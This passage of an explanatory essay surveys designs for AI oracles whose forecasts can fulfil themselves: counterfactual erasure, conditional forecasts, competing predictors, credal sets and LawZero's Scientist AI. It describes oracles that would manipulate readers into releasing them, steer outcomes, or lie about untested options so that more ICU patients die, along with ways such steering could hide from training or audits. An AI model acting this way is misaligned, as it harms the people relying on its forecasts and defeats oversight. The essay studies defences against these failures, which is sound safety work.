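Careful training also has practical drawbacks. Developers who use only forecasts that nobody reads must either rely on old events or withhold useful answers until the events are over, which takes ten years for a ten-year forecast. To avoid the delay, Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes rewarding a model's forecast based partly on its own later forecast of the same thing. Redwood argues that a model that could foresee its future mistakes would expect its later self to avoid them, so its best strategy is to forecast the final truth. It acknowledges that a shared bias, such as optimism, could build up along the chain of forecasts, but expects training to correct this quickly because a biased forecast loses points at every step.

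Training can make that correction only if the optimism is wrong. If every forecast in the chain gives the founder a 90 percent chance and her investors read the forecasts, she does have a 90 percent chance, so no forecast contains an error for training to correct.

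## Asking questions that the answer cannot affect

Training cannot correct a forecast that makes itself true, but the person asking can change the question to one whose answer cannot affect the event. Only one honest answer then remains. The person can ask a *counterfactual question*, about what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, or request a *conditional forecast*, which gives the outcome for each action the reader might take.

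### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle that has a reason to answer the counterfactual question. They assumed the worst about it: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows at least one answer that would lead people to release it. The scheme has four steps:

1. Someone asks for a number, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers before anyone knows whether people will see the answer.
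2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small.
3. If the device spares the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

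where F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn something only after an erasure, so its best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer cannot change F, so the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules holds again. Talking people into releasing the oracle would gain it nothing, because it earns zero whenever people read its answer.

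*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of two worlds to present the same reasoning. People read the answer only in the actual world, so it cannot affect the counterfactual one. The oracle's reward depends only on the counterfactual world, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

Rubi and Johannes explained that an oracle that allows for readers and one that ignores them score the same on old forecasts that nobody read. Erasure can also tell these two habits apart, because the oracle must answer while readers are waiting, without knowing whether they will see the answer. Suppose it answers 90 percent to the startup founder's question and the device erases the answer. Her chance is then 40 percent, so the oracle's expected squared error is 0.49, compared with 0.24 if it had answered 40 percent.

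The drawback is that people must sometimes go without an answer they want. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in a "planning world", an imagined world that the system uses to work out its answer. No real answers are erased, but the oracle's accuracy depends more on how well it imagines a world without those answers.

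The person asking also has to take care. An oracle can earn a reward for predicting whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. And nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

### What simpler oracles would tell the founder

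Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which picks its answer from a short list of outputs that people believe to be safe. A list containing only "yes" and "no" leaves no room for a persuasive message. Longer answers are riskier. If people trust messages of up to five bits, one oracle can choose among 32 answers, and two oracles that each give half an answer can together choose among 1,024. But the two halves might combine into a dangerous message, so people should check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

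People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so the design suits questions where publishing an answer does not change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely by naming it. The founder's question is one of these, and even a one-bit answer is enough to decide her future.

The table compares four simplified oracles that answer her. They use squared error, and "yes" counts as a forecast of 100 percent and "no" as a forecast of 0 percent.

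| How the oracle answers | What it tells the founder | Her chance after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the results of similar startups whose founders read its forecasts, ignoring its own effect on them | 10 or 90 percent, depending on early results | 10 or 90 percent |
| Picks whichever of "yes" and "no" scores better | Either, since they tie | 95 or 5 percent |
| Picks the best-scoring percentage | 0 or 100 percent, since they tie | 5 or 95 percent |
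| Predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer | 40 percent | 31 percent |

Letting the oracle choose among 101 percentages instead of two words changes nothing here, because the extremes still score best. Letting it write freely could make matters worse, since some rare message might earn a perfect score by misleading whoever records the results. Only the counterfactual oracle has a single answer to give, but that answer is the least accurate in the table, nine percentage points above the chance she ends up with.

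### The reader will read the answer

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question because it assumes that nobody reads the answer. That assumption is false once the founder reads the answer, as she knew it would be when she asked. If her beliefs affect the outcome, the answer "describes the wrong world".

An experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows how large the error can be. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When a forecast was public, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. By this formula, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and the most profitable company made 32.5 after a forecast of 25. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but not when people did.

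Each of these companies had only one honest public forecast, so there were no rival candidates to choose between. For the company that would have made 6, that forecast was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual design removed any incentive to manipulate, but it also gave up these accurate public forecasts.

A clear label can keep a counterfactual answer honest. In the election example, a counterfactual oracle would publish 90 percent, which a pollster could not honestly publish as a forecast. The oracle's answer is honest if readers understand that it describes an election in which nobody saw the figure. Investors in a hurry may still miss the condition in "40 percent if nobody had seen this" and treat the number as an ordinary forecast.

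The label can also be ambiguous. "Nobody read the answer" could mean that the founder waited for a reply that never came or that she never had an oracle to ask, and her chances may differ between the two. The world in which nobody reads the answer also becomes less like the real one as people rely on oracles more. For a hospital that plans its staffing around a daily forecast, the counterfactual answer describes a day on which the hospital has no staffing plan.

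### When the assumption contradicts the data

Instead of actually erasing answers, a developer can put the assumption into the question. According to Heitzig, earlier papers on Scientist AI suggested asking only counterfactual questions. The simplest version asks how likely an event would be if the answer were deleted or had no effect on the world. No answers have to be erased, but the assumption may contradict information the system already has.

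Suppose a newspaper prints an oracle's warning about a bank in March, and the article becomes part of the oracle's data. In June, somebody asks how likely the bank would have been to survive if nobody had read the warning. The usual formula is

P(survives, given unread) = P(survives and unread) / P(unread)

The data show that people did read the warning, so both probabilities on the right side of the formula are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The oracle could then give any answer from 0 to 100 percent without contradicting the formula, even though the question was meant to leave it only one.

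Real erasures avoid this problem because the random device gives the assumption a chance of being true. Bengio and colleagues avoid it in their newer design by treating each released answer as an *intervention*. The system sets the answer to a given value in its causal model and works out what would follow, which makes sense even for answers it has never given. However, this calculation assumes that people read the answer, so a question may again have several self-consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to separate code.

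The counterfactual question still works well when the answer cannot affect the event, as with a comet's return, because the event is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer. It also suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. Suppose an oracle warns that a dam would probably fail next spring if nobody read the warning. Engineers read it and repair the dam, which then holds. The warning was still correct, because it described what would happen if nobody read it. If the oracle had to forecast what would actually happen, any probability of failure high enough to prompt the repairs would be wrong.

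The method is less helpful to a reader who must choose between actions. A doctor who asks what would happen to a coma patient if nobody read the prognosis learns only the result of whatever the hospital would have done without one. In the earlier example, the answer is 5 percent if the hospital would have continued treatment and 0 if it would have stopped. The doctor needs both figures and must know which decision each belongs to.

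### A forecast for each action

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how asking for both figures can help even when no single forecast is correct. In its simplified example, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. A forecast above one half therefore makes the outbreak impossible, and any other forecast makes it certain.

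The forecaster can avoid the contradiction by making two forecasts, one that an outbreak is certain without distancing and one that it is impossible with distancing. The government reads both and chooses distancing. No outbreak occurs, and both forecasts remain correct.

This works because distancing carries all the influence that the forecast has on the outbreak. Boeken and colleagues call the condition *forecast-invariance* and write it as

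P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here Y is the outcome, A is the action, and do(F) means issuing the forecast F. For any given action, the outcome has the same probability whatever the forecast was, so each action has exactly one correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If a forecast could affect the outcome other than through the action, and nothing more is known about how, then in some possible cases no forecast is correct.

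This condition is hard to meet. The founder could ask for her chance of success with and without an investment of £1 million, but a gloomy forecast might still make her staff work less hard. Her chance with the investment would then depend on the oracle's answer, and several answers could be self-consistent. To rule this out, she would have to specify how hard everyone works as well as how much money she raises.

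A useful forecast must also describe what the action causes. Doctors may continue treatment mainly for patients who are less ill, so the survival rate among those patients would overstate a sicker patient's chances. Boeken and colleagues assume in their main results that no hidden factor, such as the severity of illness, affects both the action and the outcome.

### Forecasts that nobody can test

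Even when a correct forecast exists for every action, an oracle may not report it. The reader takes only one action, so only that action's forecast can be checked against what happens.

Hudson describes an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90 percent chance of dying under normal care and a 20 percent chance with extra care. If the oracle reports both figures honestly, the unit gives extra care, and the oracle's expected loss under squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely reports that extra care would raise the risk above 90 percent, the unit gives normal care, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Seventy more patients per hundred die as a result of the lie, but the only forecast anyone can check, the one for normal care, is accurate.

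Asking for a single forecast would not save these patients. If the unit gives extra care whenever the forecast risk of death is above 70 percent, no forecast is self-consistent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, the highest that does not trigger the extra care.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that the difficulty is general. As Hudson explains their result, if a reader always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably give a single predictor an incentive to be honest. In their example, one option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. If the predictor claims that the better option succeeds only a fifth of the time, the reader chooses the worse one. The predictor can then expect a higher score, because the worse option's result is easier to predict.

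The same difficulty affects decision markets, where people bet on the result of each option and an organisation uses the prices to choose. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls it a hard problem to base real decisions on such markets. It cites Othman and Sandholm's finding that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by causing a worse one.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can also reward a false forecast about the action the reader actually takes. This can happen when every nearly honest report would lead the reader to an action whose result is harder to predict. The oracle then scores better by distorting its forecasts for both actions.

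One remedy is to reward the oracle for good results. If the intensive care unit gave it one point for each patient who survived, it would average 0.8 points by being honest and 0.1 by lying. A small bonus for accuracy, less than the gap between the two actions' average scores, would then make its forecast for the chosen action exact. But someone must decide how many points each outcome earns, and the oracle now has a reason to bring about the outcomes that score highest, which is steering even if it serves the reader's interest.

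Another remedy is to penalise only the error in the forecast, not the uncertainty of the event. A single result isn't enough to separate the two, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the error from repeated cases, given at least two results for each action that occurs. The oracle then gains nothing by making patients' deaths more predictable, but it can still lie about extra care without penalty. If the lie led to normal care for everyone, the forecast for normal care would be accurate and the forecast for extra care would go untested. A single forecast for a long series of startups like the founder's would have a similar problem, because forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would all have zero error.

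The reader could instead take every action some of the time. If the unit gave normal care to one patient in a hundred, chosen at random, and counted those results about a hundred times as heavily as the others, a lie about either kind of care would lower the oracle's score. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, even rarely.

### Setting two predictors against each other

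Hudson's own remedy uses at least two predictors, each of which forecasts the result of every action. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, so that whatever one gains, the other loses. Under squared error, the first predictor's average reward is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two predictors' forecasts for the action that the reader takes, and q is the true chance. The loss from uncertainty, q(1 − q), is the same for both and cancels out. A predictor that steers the unit towards predictable deaths gains nothing, because its rival's score improves by the same amount.

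The reader also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the reader takes the more favourable forecast for each action, then chooses the action that looks best. Suppose both predictors forecast that 95 percent of patients will die with extra care. If one of them switches to the honest figure of 20 percent, the unit gives extra care, and the honest predictor's score is better than the other's by 0.56 on average.

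Exaggeration also fails. Suppose one predictor claims that only 5 percent of patients die under normal care, when the true figure is 90 percent. The unit believes this claim because it is the more favourable one. The other predictor can then report the true figure and win by 0.72, because its report does not change the unit's decision.

The proof combines these two arguments. An honest predictor has no error, so it cannot expect to lose. Since the rewards add up to zero, neither predictor can expect to win in an *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of reports that neither could improve on alone. If a lie led the reader away from the best action, one of the predictors could win by telling the truth, so no equilibrium includes such a lie. Both predictors therefore report honestly about the best action, and the reader takes it.

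The result assumes that both predictors have the true probabilities and optimize only for their rewards. Two predictors with the same error would tie, so the competition would not expose it. That is a serious concern if forecasting models are as similar as the language models in Parikh's survey. The incentive is also weaker for actions that the reader does not take. A predictor gains nothing by misreporting its forecasts for those actions, but it loses only if the misreport is large enough for its rival to exploit.

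A reader can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing among them at random, as long as both predictors know the choice will be random. Unlike the earlier scheme, this one lets the reader exclude any action they find unacceptable, so the intensive care unit would never have to withhold extra care as a test. The method is also practical for long lists of actions, because a reader who repeatedly compares one half of the remaining options with the other can find the best of a thousand in about ten comparisons.

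Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can give the required incentive whatever the reader's preferences are. Developers are therefore unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in the simulation described earlier, where ordinary training taught a model to misdescribe some of its reader's eight possible actions. One version of the remedy trained the model against an exact copy of itself. Another switched off random parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. With both versions, accuracy across all eight actions improved, and the reader's results kept rising.

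When Hudson retrained a manipulative model, the gain over simply removing the reward for influence came from the version with two different forecasts. Hudson suspects that the differences help because they give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action chosen. In this simulation, a randomly generated network determined the outcomes and a single model produced all the forecasts. It is still unknown how well the method would work with separate systems that have different information about a real hospital.

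### What conditional forecasts leave out

When an oracle gives honest conditional forecasts, the reader makes the choice that the oracle would otherwise have made. The coma patient's doctor learns both figures, neither of which depends on which outcome the oracle prefers. The doctor and family must then decide whether a 5 percent chance is worth the treatment.

Some influence remains because no list of actions is complete. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant but does not say what they would order. The oracle could predict that the diner will not enjoy a restaurant, which could lead them to order something cheap there and make the prediction come true. Asking about each dish would prevent this, though the forecast might still spoil the diner's mood. Whoever draws up the list also has influence. If a founder asks the oracle to suggest three plans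 and then forecast their results, the founder may never learn of a plan the oracle left out.

Conditional forecasts also work less well when the outcome depends on many readers at once. In Arifovic and Jiang's bank-run game, an oracle could correctly tell every player what waiting would pay if two others withdrew their money, and what it would pay if eight did. But no player can choose how many others withdraw. Each player most needs to know what the rest will do, and a trusted forecast of that could again be self-fulfilling.

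## Reporting a set of answers by a fixed rule

If a founder wants to know her chances after she hears the answer, a counterfactual question won't help, and a conditional forecast helps only if she can list everything the answer might change. Heitzig keeps the founder's original question but has the oracle report a *credal set*, a set of probabilities instead of a single number, chosen by a fixed rule. The proposal aims to stop the oracle from choosing among answers, without trying to reduce the answer's influence.

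To apply such a rule, the oracle must predict how people react to sets. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces the set C. Announcing a set with one member is the same as announcing that number, so f({p}) = g(p). Announcing the empty set ∅ amounts to declining to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline, 40 percent for the founder.

Heitzig made up a simple model of how she reacts to other sets. She looks only at the lowest and highest numbers. She responds to the midpoint m as she would to a single forecast, but the distance w between the two ends unsettles her and pulls her chance back towards the baseline:

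f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

### Why the obvious conditions fail

The oracle could list all three of the founder's candidates, 10, 80 and 90 percent. The list's midpoint is 50 percent and its width is 80 points, so her chance under the formula is about 41 percent, which is not on the list.

A condition that allows for this effect is that the chance resulting from a set must lie in the set:

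f(C) ∈ C

This rules out the list but allows too many other sets. The set {0.1} qualifies, because announcing 10 percent alone makes the founder's chance 10 percent, and {0.9} qualifies for the same reason. Asking for the smallest set doesn't decide between them, because each has one member and the empty set can't contain the resulting chance. The oracle would again have to choose between 10 and 90 percent. The whole range from 0 to 100 percent also qualifies, whatever the question, but it gives her no information.

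### Strong self-consistency

Heitzig solves this by also considering what would happen if the oracle announced only part of the set. A set is *strongly self-consistent* if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

where C′ stands for any part of C, from none of it to all of it. In words, C consists of exactly those chances that could result from announcing some part of C. Whichever part the oracle announces, the resulting chance is in C, and C contains no other numbers.

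Neither {0.1} nor {0.9} meets this condition. Declining to answer counts as announcing part of any set, and it gives the founder a 40 percent chance, which is in neither set. The whole scale also fails, because no announcement in the model gives her a chance below 5 percent or above 95 percent.

Several sets may still meet the condition, but one of them always lies inside all the others. Enlarging C never removes anything from the right-hand side of the equation, because the old parts of C lead to the same chances as before and the new parts can only add more. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any operation on sets with this property has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged.

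To prove this, call a set sealed if announcing any part of it gives a chance that is already in it. The whole scale is sealed, so sealed sets exist. Let M be the set of numbers that all sealed sets share. Any part of M is also part of every sealed set, so announcing it gives a chance that lies in every sealed set, and therefore in M. So M is sealed. If we remove from M every number that no part of M produces, the remaining set is still sealed, because its parts are parts of M and the chances they give were not removed. But M lies inside every sealed set, including this one, so nothing was removed. M therefore satisfies the equation, and it lies inside every other solution because every solution is sealed.

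The oracle reports this smallest set. The rule compares sets only by whether one contains another, so it doesn't favour high or low numbers. An oracle that always gave the lowest candidate would favour failure if the founder asked how likely she was to succeed, and success if she asked how likely she was to fail. Heitzig's rule gives matching answers to the two questions.

If no announcement can affect the event, as with a comet's return, the smallest set contains only the ordinary probability. The rule also gives an answer where no single forecast is correct. In the Covid example, the government imposes distancing only if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above one half. Silence then leads to an outbreak and a forecast of 100 percent prevents it, so the set must contain both 100 and 0 percent. Heitzig suggests using the width of the set in such cases to measure how far people's reactions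 leave a question open.

### Building the answer from silence

To find the smallest set, the oracle can start with the empty set. At each step, the next set contains every chance that could result from announcing some part of the current set. In the founder's case, the first few sets are small enough to write out.

| Step | Numbers in the set |
|---|---|
| Start | None |
| 1 | 40 percent |
| 2 | 31 and 40 percent |
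| 3 | 23, 27, 31 and 40 percent |

At the first step, the oracle has nothing to announce, which leaves the founder's chance at 40 percent. At the second, it could also announce 40 percent, which would lower her chance to 31. At the third, it could also announce 31 alone, which would give 23, or 31 and 40 together, which would give 27. A set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets, so the next set could have up to 16 members and the one after that up to 65,536. The founder's sets grow more slowly because she reacts only to the lowest and highest numbers announced.

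The lowest number keeps falling towards 10 percent but never reaches it. Heitzig therefore uses closed sets, which include every number that their members approach. If a small change in the announced set never makes the resulting chance jump, adding these limits once completes the smallest closed set. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a broad class of operations on credal sets. Starting from the smallest or largest allowed set leads to the smallest or largest solution, respectively.

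The founder's smallest set contains every value from about 10 to 26 percent, plus scattered points up to 40. It contains neither 80 nor 90 percent, because a search that starts at 40 can't get past the unstable candidate at 80. Announcing this set gives her a chance of about 22 percent by the formula, well below the 40 percent she would have had if the oracle had said nothing.

The baseline has a definite meaning, but it still determines which candidates the founder hears about, much as the starting point does in ordinary trial and correction.

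In an even-handed variant, the oracle reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every candidate. In the founder's case, the search starts from 10, 40, 80 and 90 percent. All four stay in the set because silence always leads to 40 percent and announcing any candidate alone leads to that same number. The set then grows until it covers everything from 10 to 90 percent.

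In this example, that range, 10 to 90 percent, is also the largest strongly self-consistent set. The chances that announcements could produce run from 5 to 95 percent, but Heitzig rejects this wider range as an answer because announcing parts of it can't reproduce all of it. The founder's chance is 5 percent only after a forecast of 0 percent, which is outside the range. Removing the numbers that the range can't reproduce leaves about 8 to 93 percent, and repeating the step narrows it towards 10 to 90. If the founder is told every candidate, she therefore gets the vaguest answer that the condition allows.

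### When the answer is an interval

A band of percentages followed by scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. An interval qualifies if it is the shortest one that covers every chance that could result if the oracle stayed silent or announced an interval inside it. The oracle again reports the smallest interval that qualifies.

This answer has a simple form under two assumptions. One is that g is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. The other is a *no-overshoot* condition, which requires the chance after announcing a range to lie between the chances that its two ends would produce if announced separately:

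f([s, t]) lies between g(s) and g(t)

The smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the stable candidate that trial and correction would reach from there. For the founder, it runs from 10 to 40 percent.

A reader who reacts only to the highest figure meets the no-overshoot condition, because f([s, t]) then equals g(t). So does one who reacts only to the midpoint. For the first reader, the search produces 40, 31, 23, 17 percent and so on, approaching 10. If the oracle could report any closed set, its answer would be just these numbers and their limit. Restricting it to intervals adds all the numbers in between.

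The founder in Heitzig's model violates the condition near the top of the scale. Announcing a range from 95 to 100 percent unsettles her enough to lower her chance to 92.7 percent, while announcing either end alone would give her at least 93.3 percent. Her smallest interval is still 10 to 40 percent, because the search never gets near the 95 to 100 percent range.

A smallest set also exists for events with many possible outcomes, but the interval theorem does not hold for them in general. Heitzig instead approximates convex answers with flat-sided shapes from a finite collection, which guarantees that the search ends. With d quantities and a grid of fineness k, each shape is within 3d/k of the set it approximates. For two quantities and k = 100, the error is at most 0.06, but the search is only guaranteed to end within about 1.6 billion steps.

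### What remains to choose

Once the oracle has estimated how people would react, the rule fixes the answer, so an honest oracle can no longer choose between answering 10 percent and answering 90 percent. Some discretion remains in the design of the rule, and more remains in the estimates.

Developers must decide which kinds of set to allow and whether to use the smallest answer or the even-handed one. Allowing only intervals makes no difference to the founder, since the smallest answer has the same endpoints with or without that restriction. But the even-handed range gives her a 41 percent chance, while the smallest answer gives her 22 percent. Heitzig leaves open which is better. Still, developers can make both decisions once, in public, before anyone asks a question. Two yes-or-no decisions give them two bits of choice across all questions, which leaves far less room to steer than a fresh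 choice on every question.

The meaning of silence is harder to settle in advance. As with the counterfactual question, it could mean that the oracle refuses to answer or that no oracle exists. The existence proof works either way, but the answers may differ. Suppose the founder would have an 81 percent chance if no oracle existed, but a refusal would worry her investors and lower it to 79. If she reacts only to midpoints, the interval theorem gives 81 to 90 percent when silence means no oracle and 10 to 79 percent when it means a refusal. Her chance would be 86 percent if the oracle announced the higher interval and 35 percent if it announced the lower one.

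Rubi and Johannes suggested another way to get a single answer, which is to have the oracle predict what would happen if people read something fixed in place of its forecast, such as the output of a simpler oracle. They met a similar difficulty, because somebody still has to choose the replacement.

Including the baseline can also make an answer vaguer for no benefit. In the election example, the pollster has only one honest forecast, 78 percent, so there is no choice for the rule to remove. But the candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning if the pollster says nothing and a 64 percent chance if the pollster forecasts 90, so every strongly self-consistent set must contain both 90 and 64. The rule therefore replaces a precise forecast with a range at least 26 points wide. Heitzig acknowledges that forcing the baseline into every answer may be a mistake.

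The estimates are the most serious gap, because the oracle makes new ones for every question. To work out the founder's answer, it must predict how she would react to many sets that it will never announce. In Heitzig's sketch of a working system, a neural network secretly predicts, for each interval, the chance of the outcome if the oracle announced it. Once the outcome is known, training scores the prediction for the interval the oracle announced. Nobody read that prediction, so it couldn't affect the outcome, and the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules applies. But training never scores the predictions for the other intervals, just as nobody can check forecasts for actions that the reader doesn't take.

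A single bad estimate can reverse the answer. Suppose the oracle wrongly predicts that silence would give the founder an 81 percent chance of success instead of 40, and gets everything else right. Its smallest interval is then 81 to 90 percent. Announcing this interval gives her a chance of about 83 percent, compared with 22 without the mistake. The result lies inside the interval and matches the oracle's secret prediction for that announcement, so training has no error to correct. The mistake might be an accident of training, but a system that preferred successful startups could also make it on purpose.

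Keeping the oracle silent at random times, as in the design that erases some answers before anyone reads them, would expose that error. To test the other estimates, the oracle would sometimes have to announce intervals that the rule does not select. For Heitzig, the central safety question is whether the rule really keeps the oracle from steering, or whether the choice of rule could conceal some steering.

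The range also hides the oracle's more specific prediction from the founder. When the oracle announces 10 to 90 percent, it predicts that her chance will be 41 percent. In the sketch, the oracle stores such predictions in an encrypted memory that users can't read. If the founder saw the 41 percent and reacted as she would to any single forecast, her chance would fall to about 32 percent.

### Plainer ways to show the choice

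The oracle could show people that several forecasts are possible instead of using the special rule. The table gives the founder's chance after various announcements, according to Heitzig's formula.

| What the oracle announces | Her chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 percent |
| The smallest interval, 10 to 40 percent | 22 percent |
| The list of candidates: 10, 80 and 90 percent | 41 percent |
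| The even-handed range, 10 to 90 percent | 41 percent |
| The whole scale, 0 to 100 percent | 41 percent |

In this model, the even-handed range has almost the same effect on her as saying that anything is possible. The list does too, but only because the model assumes that she ignores everything between the lowest and highest figures. A real founder might notice that two of the three figures are high and be encouraged. She would also learn more from the list than from the range, since the list shows that a confident forecast of 90 percent would have come true.

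A list can be honest if its label explains that each figure would hold only if the oracle announced it alone. The list then describes something that did not happen, like the answer to a counterfactual question. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends showing several scenarios side by side instead of a single predicted future, because a trusted but gloomy forecast could cause panic or resignation and so come true.

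An oracle that reports a complete list can't favour any candidate, but the list would shrink to a single figure of about 9 percent if the founder's chance were half a percentage point lower after every forecast. The even-handed range is just as fragile and would shrink to about 9 to 40 percent. The smallest interval would hardly change, because it doesn't depend on the optimistic candidates.

If the oracle published the whole reaction function g, the founder could see all three candidates and how easily the two optimistic ones might disappear. She could also see that any forecast between 10 and 80 percent would turn out too high. The oracle would not be selecting anything, because the curve covers every single-number forecast it could have made. However, a competitor could use the same curve to work out how gloomy a rumour would have to be to ruin her.

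The curve also shows only what happens when people hear a single number, not what happens when they see the curve itself. An investor who learns from the curve that success depends on everyone's confidence may react differently from one who hears only "90 percent". The oracle could add a forecast of what will happen once people have seen the curve, but they would react to that forecast too, and several different forecasts might each turn out to be right.

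The curve could stay accurate if the founder alone saw it and seeing it did not change how she worked. She could then pick the number her investors hear. If she picked 90 percent, they would get an honest forecast, but she would have chosen it for its effect on them.

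## Separating the predictor from the part that chooses

When a founder picks her own forecast from a published curve, the oracle works out what each possible announcement would do, and she decides which one to make. The Scientist AI design puts a similar split inside the system. A trained model called the *Predictor* estimates probabilities, and separate code called the *Scaffold*, which people can read and audit, decides what to release. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the design, wants any choice among honest answers to happen in that code, where a hidden preference would be much easier to find than in a trained network.

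### One estimate for each possible announcement

The Predictor's training target is a *Bayesian posterior*. A prior gives every possible causal model of the world a starting weight, which is higher for models with shorter descriptions. The posterior shifts weight towards the models that best explain the training data. The posterior's answer to a question is the weighted average of the models' answers. Once developers have fixed the prior and the data, each question has a single correct probability, unless the question contradicts the data.

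The founder's chance of success still depends on what the system announces. Bengio and colleagues treat each released answer as an intervention, so the Scaffold can query the Predictor for her chance of success after any given announcement. The Predictor must not treat the announcement as evidence about the past. Announcing 90 percent may change what investors do next month, but it doesn't make it more likely that her product was already good.

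The Predictor's estimates for all the possible announcements trace out the reaction function. The Scaffold looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, y is the event, x is the background information in the question, and do(answer = q) means that the system releases q. This is the condition g(p) = p again, with the Predictor's estimate of g in place of the true g. The training target was unique, but in the founder's case this equation has three solutions: 10, 80 and 90 percent.

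Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of an election in which a trusted AI's forecast would come true whichever politician it named, and said the guardrail should handle such cases. In this design, a *Guardrail* uses the Predictor to compare releasing an answer with staying silent, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm too much. More than one answer may still pass. If neither politician's victory counts as a harm, both forecasts do, and the Scaffold needs another rule to choose between them.

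### Rules that ignore the consequences

The Scaffold could use a rule that ignores what happens next. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future", but does not define this further. If it means the forecast that leaves the event most uncertain, the system would tell the founder 80 percent, which is the candidate closest to even odds and the one that training for accuracy never favours.

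Under the same rule, the newspaper that could honestly forecast a bank run at 10, 60 or 90 percent would publish 60. This is a bad result, because it makes a run more likely than not when an honest forecast of 10 percent was available. The rule selects a forecast without regard to whether it makes a bank run more likely.

Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to use any explicit criterion that somebody audits, including a preference for the less harmful candidate. If no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the Covid example, a forecast of 50 percent leads to no distancing, so the outbreak is certain and the forecast is off by 50 points. A forecast of 51 percent leads to distancing, which prevents the outbreak, so the forecast is off by 51 points. The rule would choose 50 percent because its error is one point smaller, even though that forecast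 leads to an outbreak.

An auditor could discover this by reading the rule and working through an example. Nobody can do that with billions of trained weights, which is the best argument for moving the choice into the Scaffold.

### Swapping futures that the prior treats alike

Moving the choice out of the Predictor helps less if training teaches the Predictor to skew its estimates towards some outcome. LawZero guards against this with *consequence-invariance*, which is defined by swapping two futures that share the same past and that the prior treats alike. The swap is made everywhere, including in the questions people ask. After the swap, an invariant Predictor gives the second future the probability it originally gave the first. An invariant training process gives a Predictor and its swapped version the same score and adjusts them in matching ways.

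The ideal posterior has this property because it depends only on the prior and the data. Swapping the futures changes neither, because the data lie in the past. Rewarding outcomes breaks the property. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but one tends to bring about a future its developers like. If training scores that one higher for this reason, swapping the futures would reverse the scores.

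In practice, developers must train on a fixed dataset, and they must not choose between versions of the Predictor by how well each version's released forecasts turned out. They may add those results to the data for a later training run.

The moving marker, for which any announced chance from 25 to 75 percent comes true, shows what the property rules out. Each move can be modeled with a random number r between 0 and 1, with the marker going right if r is below the announced chance q. Replacing every r with 1 − r and every q with 1 − q reflects the future, so each move to the right becomes a move to the left.

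If the prior treats all announcements as equally likely, the reflected future is as likely as the original. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy, for every position z,

Q(right, from z) = 1 − Q(right, from −z)

An invariant Predictor that announces 75 percent when the marker is at 40 must announce 25 percent when it is at −40, and 50 percent when it is at zero. A Predictor steering towards 100 would announce 75 percent at both 40 and −40. Because the invariant Predictor's forecast at −40 pushes the marker further from 100, it cannot bring the marker to 100 from every position.

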